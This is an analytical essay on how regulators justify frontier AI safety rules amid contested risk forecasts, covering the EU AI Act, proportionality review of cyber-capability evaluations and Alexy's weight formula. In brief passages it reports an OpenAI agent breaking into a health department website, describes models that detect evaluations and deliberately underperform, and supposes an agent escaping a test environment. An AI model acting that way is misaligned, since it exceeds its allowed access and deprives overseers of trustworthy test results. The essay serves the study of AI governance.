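# How regulators justify frontier AI safety rules when risk forecasts are uncertain and contested

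## The rules, the forecasts behind them and the values they serve

Frontier AI safety rules are laws and voluntary commitments under which developers of the most capable AI models look for serious dangers in those models and take steps to contain them. Governments have adopted most of these rules since 2025, before most of the harm they target has occurred. Regulators therefore cannot justify them in the usual way, by pointing to a record of injuries that the rules would have prevented. They have to offer a forecast of what may happen and a view of how much a society should give up to avoid it. Experts dispute the forecasts, and expertise alone cannot settle how much to give up.

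"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that develop them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and research, whereas older systems typically did one. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) gives the Australian government's definition as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". Both definitions are relative, so a model can fall behind the frontier when better ones appear, but any danger it poses remains. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that models behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

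Misuse means deliberately using an AI model to cause harm, for example to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. It differs from damage that no user intended, as when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health department website in June 2026. That intrusion prompted Australia's plan for an AI safety regulator, reported in Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. Misuse is also hard to tell from ordinary use by looking at the model alone, because a model that can find a flaw in a program can do so for the program's owner or for an attacker. Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* describes a government advisory on how the same models can strengthen cyber defence and let attackers work faster, more cheaply and at greater scale.

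### Why a rule made in advance needs a forecast

A forecast is a statement of how likely a future event is, in the form of a probability, a range or a scenario. Much of the law doesn't need forecasts. After an injury, a court uses evidence about the past to decide who caused it and orders compensation or punishment. A rule that applies before an injury involves comparing a future with the rule to one without it, and nobody has observed either. Even a successful rule leaves little evidence that it worked. If a developer tests a model, repairs a weakness and no attack follows, the result is equally consistent with the rule having worked and with there never having been much danger.

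Regulators accept this handicap because some harm is hard to undo. A British parliamentary committee heard that developers cannot reliably recall some models once copies have spread widely, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, grants that monitoring in advance can reveal faults before they harm anyone, but adds that rules made in advance usually risk prescribing too much and harming innovation. That warning is also a forecast, as is the belief that developers will manage well enough if governments leave them alone.

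The forecasts in public debate are hard to combine because they specify different things. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure in the next two years, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). This warning includes an event and a period but no probability. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. His estimate has no date and hardly describes an event that an observer could check. Neither statement, as it stands, would let an official work out how much a particular safety test would achieve.

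### The rules in December 2026

The main rules, and the places where a rule is still missing, are these:

- European Union: the AI Act, binding law, with duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" (roughly, large-scale harm that can spread through the many products that rely on one model).
- California: the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, binding since January 2026.
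- New York: the RAISE Act, which has passed into law and takes effect in January 2027.
- Illinois: the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which takes effect in January 2027, with audit duties from January 2028.
- Australia: a government proposal of 10 November 2026, with no draft bill and no thresholds yet.
- United States (federal): the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which is voluntary.
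- United Kingdom: no frontier AI statute, and voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute, a government body.

The European statute is the broadest of these, and Mondaq, a legal commentary site, calls it the world's most comprehensive AI-specific legislation. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie gives the dates for California and New York, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives those for Illinois. Lawyers disagree about the combined effect of the three state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto national standard, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork. The difference affects any cost estimate, because a developer pays less to meet one standard than several.

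There are no binding federal rules yet. Under the accord, companies promise internal controls on their models, a team to run those controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the end of January. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious frontier AI bills before Congress. None has passed, but each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

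Britain shows how directly a forecast can drive policy. In October 2026, Kanishka Narayan (2026), the minister for artificial intelligence, referred in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to the "extraordinary predictions" that the public had recently heard from AI companies and their employees. He said that the government took such warnings extremely seriously and would "legislate wherever necessary". He did not specify a level of danger that would make legislation necessary.

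### Three questions that debate runs together

In early December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the US Senate that it was "insane to continue building" a technology that many of the most knowledgeable people say "we cannot control" and that could have "disastrous consequences". AP's report on the speech also noted his proposal for a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. His statement combines claims about how likely and how bad the harm would be with a judgment about whether the benefits of continuing are worth it. The opposing camp also combines forecasts and values in short statements. President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, which is a claim about likelihood, and has put beating China first, which is largely a claim about what matters.

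The likelihood of harm is an empirical question. For example, evidence bears on whether a new model will help someone bring down a power grid within two years, even if nobody can settle the question before regulators have to decide.

How bad the harm would be is partly an empirical question, because investigators can count deaths and add up repair bills. But someone also has to decide how a death compares with a sum of money, or whether one disaster that kills a thousand people is worse than a thousand accidents that kill one person each. These are value judgements, which measurement alone cannot settle.

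The size of a safety rule's cost is a factual question, but how much cost is worth bearing to avoid the harm is a value judgement. The British committee, drawing on OECD productivity estimates, calculated that AI could make the country's economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. If a safety rule slowed that growth, estimates of both its cost and its benefit would depend on forecasts. People could accept the £400 billion figure and still disagree about how much growth to give up for a given gain in safety. On public opinion, AP and the research centre NORC found in September 2026 that 64% of Americans think AI has developed "too fast". That is some evidence of the pace people will accept, but very little evidence of how likely an attack is.

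California's statute sets numerical thresholds for the severity of a catastrophe but not for its likelihood. The law firm Goodwin (2025) summarises the statute as defining a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that one incident involving a frontier model will kill or badly injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The severity thresholds are a choice, since no study could show that the line belongs at 50 people rather than 30. The definition does not specify how large a chance counts as "material".

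People who agree on a forecast can still disagree about a rule. Suppose two officials agree that there is a 1 in 100 chance in a given year that a new model helps someone shut down a hospital network. One would delay every release by a month to halve that chance. The other would not, because the delay also holds back tools that hospitals could use. More data on attacks will not resolve their disagreement. Two other officials might put the chance at 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 and still both support the delay, because both consider even 1 in 1,000 too high.

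The British committee wants to assign the questions to different people. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide what risks society should accept, the AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the result. A similar division appears in the theory of risk-based regulation, in which regulators direct most of their effort at the greatest dangers. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) lists five tasks that any such regulator faces, taken from the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin. The regulator must define who or what is at risk, set the level of risk it will tolerate, assess the risk, sort risks into categories, and tie those categories to institutions and resources. Only the assessment seems to be a matter of measurement, and Fry doubts even that, arguing that the idea of risk already reflects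 a view of whose interests count.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Statutes use the word "risk" for almost any danger. Decision theorists use it more narrowly, for situations in which the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, at least to a good approximation. Meat inspection comes close to meeting this definition. European inspectors look for bacteria such as *Salmonella*, and with enough test results and illness records, an authority can estimate how many people per million servings will fall ill, though not which people.

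Under uncertainty, the possible outcomes are clear enough, but nobody has a well-founded probability for them. The AI-powered attack on British infrastructure is an example. Officials can describe a power cut or a hospital shutdown and roughly what each would cost. But they have no long record of comparable years from which to calculate how often such attacks happen, and both the models and the defences keep changing.

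Under deep uncertainty, the parties cannot agree on probabilities, or even on which outcomes are possible. The long-run consequences of superintelligence fit this description. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares pursuing it to playing Russian roulette, while the US president dismisses the warnings altogether. Their disagreement is about more than one number in a shared model, and more of the same data would probably not bring them closer. Fry uses the term a little differently, for cases in which the probability and impact of a bad outcome cannot be calculated, and argues that some AI technologies fall into this category. On that view, a law that sorts such technologies by risk lacks the measurements it needs to do so.

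### A costly test for help with cyberattacks

For example, a regulator might consider a rule requiring developers to test each new frontier model, before release, for how much it could help someone plan a cyberattack. If the model gave too much help, the developer would have to add safeguards or withhold it. Experts disagree about the danger. The test would take specialist staff, computing power and several weeks, during which customers could not use the model, even to defend their own systems.

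The rule will prevent a serious attack only if several conditions are met, and the experts may disagree about any of them. The model must be able to do something useful to an attacker that existing tools cannot. Without the rule, someone with bad intentions would have to get hold of the model, attempt an attack, get past the defences of the day and cause great damage. The test must also catch the problem, and the safeguards that follow must work. A laboratory can measure fairly well what the model adds to existing tools. It is much less able to estimate how many people will attempt an attack, and the attackers' choices may depend on the rule itself, since they can turn to another model.

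The case is invented, but governments have faced similar situations. In 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. According to The Next Web, an earlier draft proposed mandatory testing over 90 days. Testing is also voluntary in Britain, where Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the AI Security Institute before release. Mondaq describes this as a first for a major model.

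The regulator could base its decision on any of five positions. Under proportionality review, it may require the test if the test is suitable for reducing the harm, necessary, and not so burdensome for developers that the burden outweighs the benefit. Cost-benefit analysis supports the test if the harm it is likely to prevent is worth more than its total cost. On the precautionary view, the regulator may act because the possible harm is serious, before science has established that the danger is real. A fourth position is that the regulator should impose no binding duty until the evidence of danger is stronger. The fifth is that the first rules should mainly gather evidence, with stricter duties to follow if the evidence supports them. This is close to how Brookings, a Washington research institute, describes California's approach.

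## The three-step proportionality test applied to AI model evaluations

Proportionality is a binding principle of European Union law that limits what a regulator may demand, even for a good purpose. A measure has to be suitable, necessary and balanced. It is suitable if it pursues a legitimate aim and reaches a minimum level of effectiveness. It is necessary if no equally effective measure would be less restrictive. It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

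A measure fails the necessity step only if a less burdensome alternative would be equally effective. Suppose the invented cyberattack test described above takes three weeks, and a two-day test would reveal almost as much. The shorter test is slightly less effective, so it does not make the longer one unnecessary. A developer who thinks three weeks is too long for so small a gain has to argue instead that the burden is clearly out of proportion to the benefit, a standard that favours the regulator. Courts also give regulators some discretion when an assessment is technically complex.

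### What the AI Act requires and what the Commission can enforce

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers, the companies that put general-purpose models with systemic risk on the European market. *Article 55*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the provision, lists four duties. Providers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, which deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack. The article does not specify how many evaluations providers must run or how much they must spend on them.

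*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a fuller procedure for companies that choose to follow it. A company that signs the Code's Safety and Security chapter identifies its model's systemic risks, estimates the probability and severity of each, decides whether the risks are acceptable, and goes ahead only if they are. The estimates can be numbers or labels such as "moderate". The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard has to show the Commission, the EU's executive, that it complies in some other adequate way.

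The chapter's preamble invokes both proportionality and precaution, without ranking them. Signatories accept that the depth of testing and paperwork should match the size of the systemic risk. They also accept that some systemic risks are too poorly understood for a complete assessment, so they should extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption to identify risks. These principles are hard to combine because matching scrutiny to the size of a risk requires some estimate of that size, and precaution matters most when nobody has a good estimate.

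The chapter's definition of "appropriate" also leaves out balancing. Many of the chapter's duties call for "appropriate" measures, and the glossary, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, defines the word as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. Read alone, this definition would require a company to run any test that is useful and not wasteful, however great the burden, so the limit has to come from the preamble's commitment to proportionality.

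Companies also set their own criteria for acceptable risk. They have to justify the criteria, add a safety margin for errors in their assessments, and send their reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The British committee proposed nearly the reverse, with ministers deciding how much risk is acceptable.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026. The AI Office can now request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s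 First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October the Commission was still reviewing replies, and Arab48 noted that the requests were not in themselves findings of a breach.

The Commission also has stronger powers. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

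Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The lawyer Stijn Huijts argues that internal research models and testing before release generally fall outside the Act. If he is right, the Act might not cover an AI agent that escaped from a developer's test environment, although signatories of the Code have agreed to assess risks during development too.

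Enforcement makes proportionality useful in practice. A provider may now face a fine for refusing a request for one more evaluation, so if it considers the request excessive, it needs a way to show why.

### Measuring information and burden

Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, tried to work out what the three steps mean for a single evaluation. Their article, published in *Science* in February 2026, grew out of workshops that the AI Office had convened. Of its 22 authors, nine worked at the AI Office and two at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. They wrote in a personal capacity, and the article does not represent the AI Office's views, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026). The article is still the best available indication of how people close to enforcement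 approach the problem.

The article equates the effectiveness of an evaluation with its informational value, meaning how much the result reveals about the risk in question. It gives four criteria for judging whether that value is high enough for the evaluation to be suitable:

- Realistic: the evaluation reflects real conditions, such as incomplete information, unusual system settings and human behaviour.
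- Sensitive: it can detect meaningful changes in performance. A test on which every model scores close to zero, or close to full marks, cannot.
- Specific: it measures something that matters to the risk, such as a skill needed at some stage of an attack.
- Rigorous: it follows the science of measurement, so that the results are valid and reliable.

An evaluation can meet each criterion to different degrees. Mougan and colleagues would decide case by case, with input from scientists, how fully it must meet them, and they list the minimum informational value as a research problem. That seems only partly right, because scientists can estimate how often a weak test would miss a dangerous model, but how many misses are too many depends on how bad a miss would be and how much people would give up to avoid it.

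In the article, an evaluation's burden consists of its intrusiveness and the resources it requires. An evaluation is intrusive if it interferes with the provider's business, its users or the model, for example by requiring access to sensitive components. The draft rules for the Commission's own evaluations, on which the Future of Life Institute (2026) commented, would also allow intrusive measures, such as ordering a provider to disable logging. Resources include the computing power, time and staff needed to develop and run the evaluation.

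Let E(x) be the effectiveness of an evaluation x, and B(x) its burden. The evaluation is suitable if E(x) reaches the required minimum. It is necessary if no other evaluation y has E(y) ≥ E(x) and B(y) < B(x). The evaluations that pass both steps lie on a Pareto frontier, along which a regulator can get more information only by imposing more burden. The third step, balancing, is to choose a point on that frontier.

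Suppose, for example, that a regulator can score information on a scale of 0 to 100, requires a score of at least 20, and measures burden in staff-days.

| Evaluation | Information | Burden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice quiz | 10 | 1 | Not suitable |
| Guided hacking task | 30 | 2 | On the frontier |
| Realistic hacking task | 60 | 10 | On the frontier |
| Badly designed realistic task | 55 | 20 | Not necessary |
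| Full attack simulation | 80 | 30 | On the frontier |

The badly designed task drops out because the better one yields more information for half the burden, leaving three evaluations. Moving from the realistic task to the full simulation would add 20 points of information for 20 staff-days, but the table doesn't show whether that is worthwhile. The answer depends on how much harm the model could do, since the extra information may never change a decision about a model that is probably harmless, while 20 staff-days is a trivial burden if the model might help someone shut down a power grid.

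Real evaluations are harder to compare, because one may be more realistic and another more rigorous. If the regulator keeps the criteria separate, it can rule out an expensive evaluation only when a cheaper one matches it on every criterion, which will rarely happen. If the regulator combines the criteria into one score, someone has to choose the weights. Mougan and colleagues propose a coherent set of metrics that allows for measurement error. They write that where the evidence is still incomplete or ambiguous, deciding whether the remaining differences matter takes "a normative judgment". If the differences are negligible, the evaluations count as equally effective and only the cheapest is necessary.

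That judgement can change the outcome. Suppose a sixth evaluation in the table scored 58, two points less than the ten-day realistic task, and took six days. The realistic task is no longer necessary if that loss of information is negligible, but both evaluations stay on the frontier if it matters. Necessity therefore depends here on how much someone values a small amount of information, even though it looks like the most technical of the three steps.

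The article offers two considerations for balancing. The first is the model's risk profile, meaning the latest estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is, and how much confidence that estimate deserves. Where no estimate exists, a regulator can start from early indicators such as the training data, the number of likely users, and whether anyone can download the model. The second is the provider's capacity. The same evaluation burdens a small company more than a large one, and a constraint counts for less if the company created it, so a developer that leaves its testing until the week before launch would presumably have a weak objection to delay.

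The paper then suggests testing in tiers. A regulator would begin with cheap methods, such as simple questions, and move to more expensive ones if the results were inconclusive or suggested danger. Testing can stop if a model clearly fails an easy version of a task, because it is then unlikely to manage the hard version in the real world. The Code of Practice has a similar arrangement, with lighter evaluations throughout a model's life and a full assessment at least before release.

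Mougan and colleagues also use tiered testing to reconcile proportionality with precaution. They would give considerable weight to continuing tests until evaluators have adequate confidence in their risk estimate, so uncertainty counts in favour of more testing. A developer might object that an uncertain danger is a poor reason to impose a definite cost. Starting with inexpensive tests limits that objection, but Mougan and colleagues do not specify how much confidence is adequate, and testing costs more as the required confidence rises.

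The savings depend on models failing the first test because they lack the ability it measures. A model may instead fail because the testers did not draw out its full abilities (under-elicitation). The Code lists this among the errors that a safety margin should cover, and its definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. Failing an easy test is a good reason to stop testing only if evaluators can rule out both explanations. The first tier may also save little at the frontier, where a strong model will often pass the easy test and have to take the harder ones.

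### Three ways to test for help with hacking

The article examines one misuse scenario, in which a malicious person uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in open-source software. It considers three existing evaluation methods, all of which give the model tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses step by step in a controlled environment.

| Method | What the model faces | Main advantage | Burden |
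|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Weaknesses planted in code, with the relevant segments pointed out | A failure is informative | Low |
| BountyBench | Conditions closer to those of security experts, with a wider range of tasks | Shows gradual differences in ability | Higher, with several systems to set up |
| CyberGym | A larger and more varied set of weaknesses, from discovery to exploitation | More realistic, with firmer statistics | Apparently the highest |

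All three evaluations leave out some kinds of attack, such as breaking codes. Mougan and colleagues do not think this makes them unsuitable. They require only that an evaluation be specific and realistic enough for one concrete scenario, with no early sign that it lacks sensitivity or rigour, and they describe this as "arguably enough".

All three then pass the necessity step, because each can reach a level of effectiveness that neither of the others could reach with less burden. HonestCyberEval is the least burdensome way to get a small amount of information. It cannot replace BountyBench, because it points the model to the faulty lines, help that real attackers do not have, so success on it is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench cannot replace CyberGym, which covers more cases and so gives results that are less likely to be luck. CyberGym does not make the other two unnecessary, because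 it is more burdensome.

Some versions of each method may still be unnecessary. A method can be run on ten tasks or a thousand, with or without extra tools for the model, and each version is a separate point on the graph. A regulator could reject a CyberGym run so small that BountyBench would reveal as much at lower cost. But the necessity step doesn't rule out any of the three methods altogether, so the regulator has to choose among them at the balancing step.

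The paper does not give a definite answer here, but it suggests that a regulator might require HonestCyberEval by default and turn to BountyBench or CyberGym if there were signs of higher risk. It adds that an actual decision would need all the evidence about the particular model and ultimately requires "a scientifically grounded normative judgment".

The frontier also makes the case look more quantitative than it is. The article does not report measured costs or effectiveness scores, and its graph is an illustration. Its ranking of the three methods is plausible but based on descriptions of how they work. Vasilios Mavroudis, who co-wrote the article, also helped create HonestCyberEval, so the ranking is not fully independent. Measured figures might show that one of the methods is redundant for some models, and the necessity step would then matter more than it does in the article.

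### What the three steps settle

Mougan and colleagues explicitly call for a value judgement when deciding whether a small difference in information matters and when choosing the final balance. Their method implicitly requires at least two more, because someone has to set the minimum amount of information that makes an evaluation suitable and decide when confidence in a risk estimate is adequate.

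A sceptic could therefore object that the test only puts the questions in order. Two regulators with different values could follow every step correctly, and one would stop at HonestCyberEval while the other insisted on CyberGym. Both could call their decisions proportionate, though each decision would rest on a preference that the test did not supply. On this view the test may even do some harm, because a value judgement is harder to spot in a process that looks scientific than in a minister's speech.

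Putting the questions in order opens the regulator's reasons to challenge. The regulator has to name the risk, explain what the evaluation reveals about it, and explain why a cheaper evaluation would reveal less, rather than simply assert that safety comes first. A provider can then dispute one of these claims without having to win an argument about values. If it can produce an equally informative evaluation at half the cost, the original demand fails the necessity step.

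This reply works well for necessity and much less well for balancing. A provider can prove that a less burdensome evaluation exists, but it cannot prove in the same way that three more weeks of testing are too many. It can only argue that the burden is clearly excessive, which will rule out extreme demands but leave a wide range of lawful ones. Better metrics would help with some disputes, particularly over whether two evaluations are equally informative. The authors hope for such metrics and warn that regulators have more scope for normative judgement without them. But no metric for information can determine how much burden a given amount of information justifies.

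The reply also assumes that the people who might object can see the reasons. Under the Code, a signatory must give the AI Office a detailed justification for considering its model's risks acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The public receives only a summary, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Commission has not named the companies that received its safety requests. So providers and the Commission may be able to contest each other's reasoning, but outsiders who think both have accepted too much risk have little information to support an objection.

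I think the sceptic is right about the cyber case and too harsh about the test in general.

The three steps would exclude a general-knowledge quiz that reveals nothing about hacking, and an expensive evaluation that a cheaper one could replace, but they do not determine the choice among HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym. These exclusions would save providers money, and regulators who disagree about values could still agree on them.

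### From one evaluation to a whole law

The paper assesses evaluations and takes Article 55 of the AI Act as given. It examines how much testing a regulator may require once a legislature has decided that providers must test. It does not address whether the AI Act itself is a mistake. Lawyers can apply the same three steps to a whole law, but they have to compare different quantities.

The first difference between an evaluation and a safety law is the benefit each is meant to provide. An evaluation succeeds if it provides information, even if it shows that the model is harmless. A safety law is meant to reduce harm, which depends not only on information but also on the other factors described earlier, such as attackers' choices, that largely cannot be studied in a laboratory. Researchers can learn a good deal about CyberGym by running it on several models, but they cannot learn in the same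 way how many attacks Article 55 will prevent. The suitability of the law therefore depends much more on a forecast.

The burden of a single evaluation is mainly the provider's money, time and exposure, while the burden of a law also includes losses to customers, defenders and the wider economy. It also depends on how many companies the law covers. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that the Act's threshold for computing power might soon cover hundreds of models. Duties that are balanced for a dozen large developers may not be balanced for a much larger and more varied group.

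Tiered testing is also harder to copy in legislation. A regulator can move from a cheap evaluation to a costly one within weeks, as results come in. A legislature usually needs much longer to amend a statute, unless the law already includes the later steps.

The necessity step changes most, because a regulator can compare three evaluations by running them on the same model, but nobody can compare three legal systems by running them on the same society. The alternatives to a testing law include making developers pay for damage, relying on voluntary tests, and requiring only that companies report incidents. Europe, California and Britain have chosen different rules, which offers some basis for comparison. That comparison is limited because they differ in many other ways and the same models are sold in all three.

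There will rarely be good evidence on whether a milder law would work equally well, so the result may depend on who has to prove the point. If the legislature must show that no milder law would be as effective, few frontier AI laws could pass the necessity step, but few could fail it if the companies must show that a milder law would work as well.

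## How balancing tests and courts treat an uncertain prediction

A court hearing a challenge to a frontier AI law must decide how much certainty to demand, and from whom, without waiting for events to prove the forecast right or wrong. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy offered a formula in which less reliable premises count for less. Judges rarely use calculations, but they face the same problem when they choose a standard of review, which determines how strictly they examine the facts and predictions behind a rule.

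### Alexy's weight formula

Alexy regards constitutional rights as principles, which a state must fulfil as far as the facts and competing principles allow. A duty to protect life may support a safety test while the freedom to run a business counts against it, and both principles remain valid whichever prevails. *A Theory of Constitutional Rights* (1985; English translation 2002) sets out a "law of balancing", under which the more a measure impairs one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other.

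In *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003) he turned this law into a quotient. The weight of principle 1 against principle 2 in a given case is:

(I₁ × W₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

I is the intensity of interference, which is how severely a measure restricts one principle or how much forgoing the measure would harm the principle it serves. W is the abstract weight, a principle's importance apart from the case at hand. If the two principles have equal abstract weights, the weights cancel out. R is the reliability of the premises, or how certain it is what would happen with and without the measure.

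Alexy scores intensity as 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. He scores the reliability of the premises as 1 if they are certain, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false. The intensity scores double at each step because he thinks interference with a right becomes harder and harder to justify as it grows more serious.

One of Alexy's examples is a 1997 decision in which the German Constitutional Court upheld compulsory health warnings on tobacco packets. He classes the warnings as a light interference with the manufacturers' freedom to trade, and the danger of smoking as serious. If the abstract weights are equal and the premises are certain, the quotient is 4, so the warnings are clearly justified. A total ban on tobacco would be a serious interference, and the quotient would fall to 1.

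Under Alexy's second law of balancing, the more heavily a measure interferes with a right, the more certain its underlying premises must be. Legislators may therefore impose minor restrictions based on a fairly weak forecast, but they need a much stronger forecast to impose severe ones.

In *Formal Principles* (2014), a reply to his critics, Alexy split R into empirical and normative reliability and multiplied the two. Empirical reliability concerns facts, such as whether attackers would use a model, while normative reliability concerns evaluations, such as whether a three-week delay is a moderate interference with a company's freedom.

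### The cyberattack test on Alexy's scale

Consider again the rule that would require developers to test whether each new model can help with cyberattacks before releasing it. Suppose the danger is serious (4), the burden on developers is moderate (2) and certain, and the abstract weights are equal. If the danger is certain, the quotient is 4 / 2 = 2, and the rule is justified. If the danger is only plausible, the quotient is (4 × 1/2) / 2 = 1. If it is only not evidently false, the quotient is (4 × 1/4) / 2 = 1/2, and the developers' freedom prevails.

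A quotient of 1 is a stalemate. Alexy holds that the constitution then neither requires nor forbids the measure, so a court should accept the legislature's decision whether or not to adopt it.

The next table adds a lighter and a heavier burden to the same calculation, which shows his second law at work.

| Burden on developers | Danger certain | Danger plausible | Danger not evidently false |
|---|---|---|---|
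| Light (1) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Moderate (2) | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Serious (4) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

A rule that burdens developers only lightly survives even if the forecast behind it is speculative. But a danger must be certain just to weigh as much as a serious burden, such as a ban on releasing new models.

The whole premise must be reliable, including all the conditions, described earlier, under which the test would prevent an attack. If a laboratory has established what the model can do but the claim about attackers is only plausible, the whole premise is at best plausible. Many frontier rules with moderate burdens would probably result in the stalemate, where the decision belongs to elected politicians.

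Normative doubt can change that result. Suppose the empirical premises about the danger are only plausible, and so is the judgment that the harm should count as serious. R is then 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the quotient for the moderate burden falls from 1 to 1/2. A court using the refined formula would strike down a rule that it would have left to the legislature under the older one.

### Incommensurable values and false precision

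Critics have long complained that balancing compares things that have no common measure. Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court said in 1988 that it was like asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected in *Between Facts and Norms* that judges have no rational standards for weighing values, so they weigh them arbitrarily or by habit.

Alexy replies that judges compare, from the single point of view of the constitution, how seriously a measure or its absence would impair each principle, so they don't have to compare life with commerce in the abstract. He says people make such judgements sensibly all the time. Hardly anyone, for example, would call a printed warning a more serious interference with the tobacco trade than a ban on cigarettes.

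This answer works well for cases that lie far apart on the scale, but frontier AI rules often don't. A developer may call three weeks of testing a moderate burden while a regulator calls it light. If the danger is plausible, the developer's label gives a quotient of 1, which makes the rule optional, and the regulator's gives 2, which makes it clearly justified. Two reasonable judges could both adopt the point of view the constitution supplies and still choose different labels.

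Critics also say the formula is falsely precise, since nothing in law corresponds to a quotient of exactly 1. Alexy answers that the numbers stand for judgements that lawyers must defend with arguments. He says the formula shows the structure of those arguments, as a syllogism shows the structure of a deduction, and does not replace them with measurement.

The reply is fair, but the choice of numbers still affects the outcome. Alexy himself allows a finer scale, which divides each of the three classes into three grades, with values that double from 1 to 256. A burden in the middle of the moderate class scores 16, and a serious danger scores 64, 128 or 256. If the danger is merely not evidently false and R stays at 1/4, the quotient is 1, 2 or 4. The coarse scale gave 1/2 for the same case. A defender could fix this by also refining the reliability scale, but he could not work out how to refine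 it from the facts about AI.

The formula also has no separate place for probability. Suppose good data showed that untested models would shut down a hospital network in one year out of a hundred. The premise is certain, so R is 1, even though the harm will probably not occur in any given year. A lawyer could treat a small chance of serious harm as a moderate danger, or lower R to reflect the small chance, but R cannot go below 1/16 even on the refined version. Neither option would distinguish well between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and the top of the coarse scale treats fifty deaths and a million deaths alike. The formula is therefore too crude for rare catastrophes, which is nearly the opposite of the usual complaint about it.

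### Climate-style scenarios for the AI Act

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, in *AI Risk Assessment*, propose a way to improve the inputs. They worked from the 2023 draft of the AI Act, which sorted AI systems into four risk categories, from minimal to unacceptable, largely by area of use. They object that this sets a system's risk level in advance, even though the same system may be fairly safe in one setting and harmful in another. As a result, the rules will be too strict in some cases and too lax in others.

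Their alternative borrows from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. To estimate the damage from a flood, climate researchers combine the hazard (such as the height of the water) with exposure (who and what is in its way), vulnerability (how easily they come to harm) and the response. They also consider what drives each of these factors and how the risk interacts with other risks.

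In the hospital example, the hazard would be a model that helps attackers. Exposure would depend on how many hospitals run the software under attack, vulnerability on whether they have patched known flaws, and response on backups and emergency plans. Separating these factors lets officials see which part of a forecast is weak. They may know a lot about unpatched hospital software but very little about how many attackers there are.

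The second stage is Alexy's test. Novelli and colleagues would weigh the values that an AI system helps or harms against how strongly the safety measures interfere with those values. The result would indicate whether the system's risk category suits the scenario or imposes a grossly disproportionate burden. They suggest that officials could use the method to write detailed standards, companies could use it for internal risk management, and companies that deploy a system could use it to contest a "high-risk" label.

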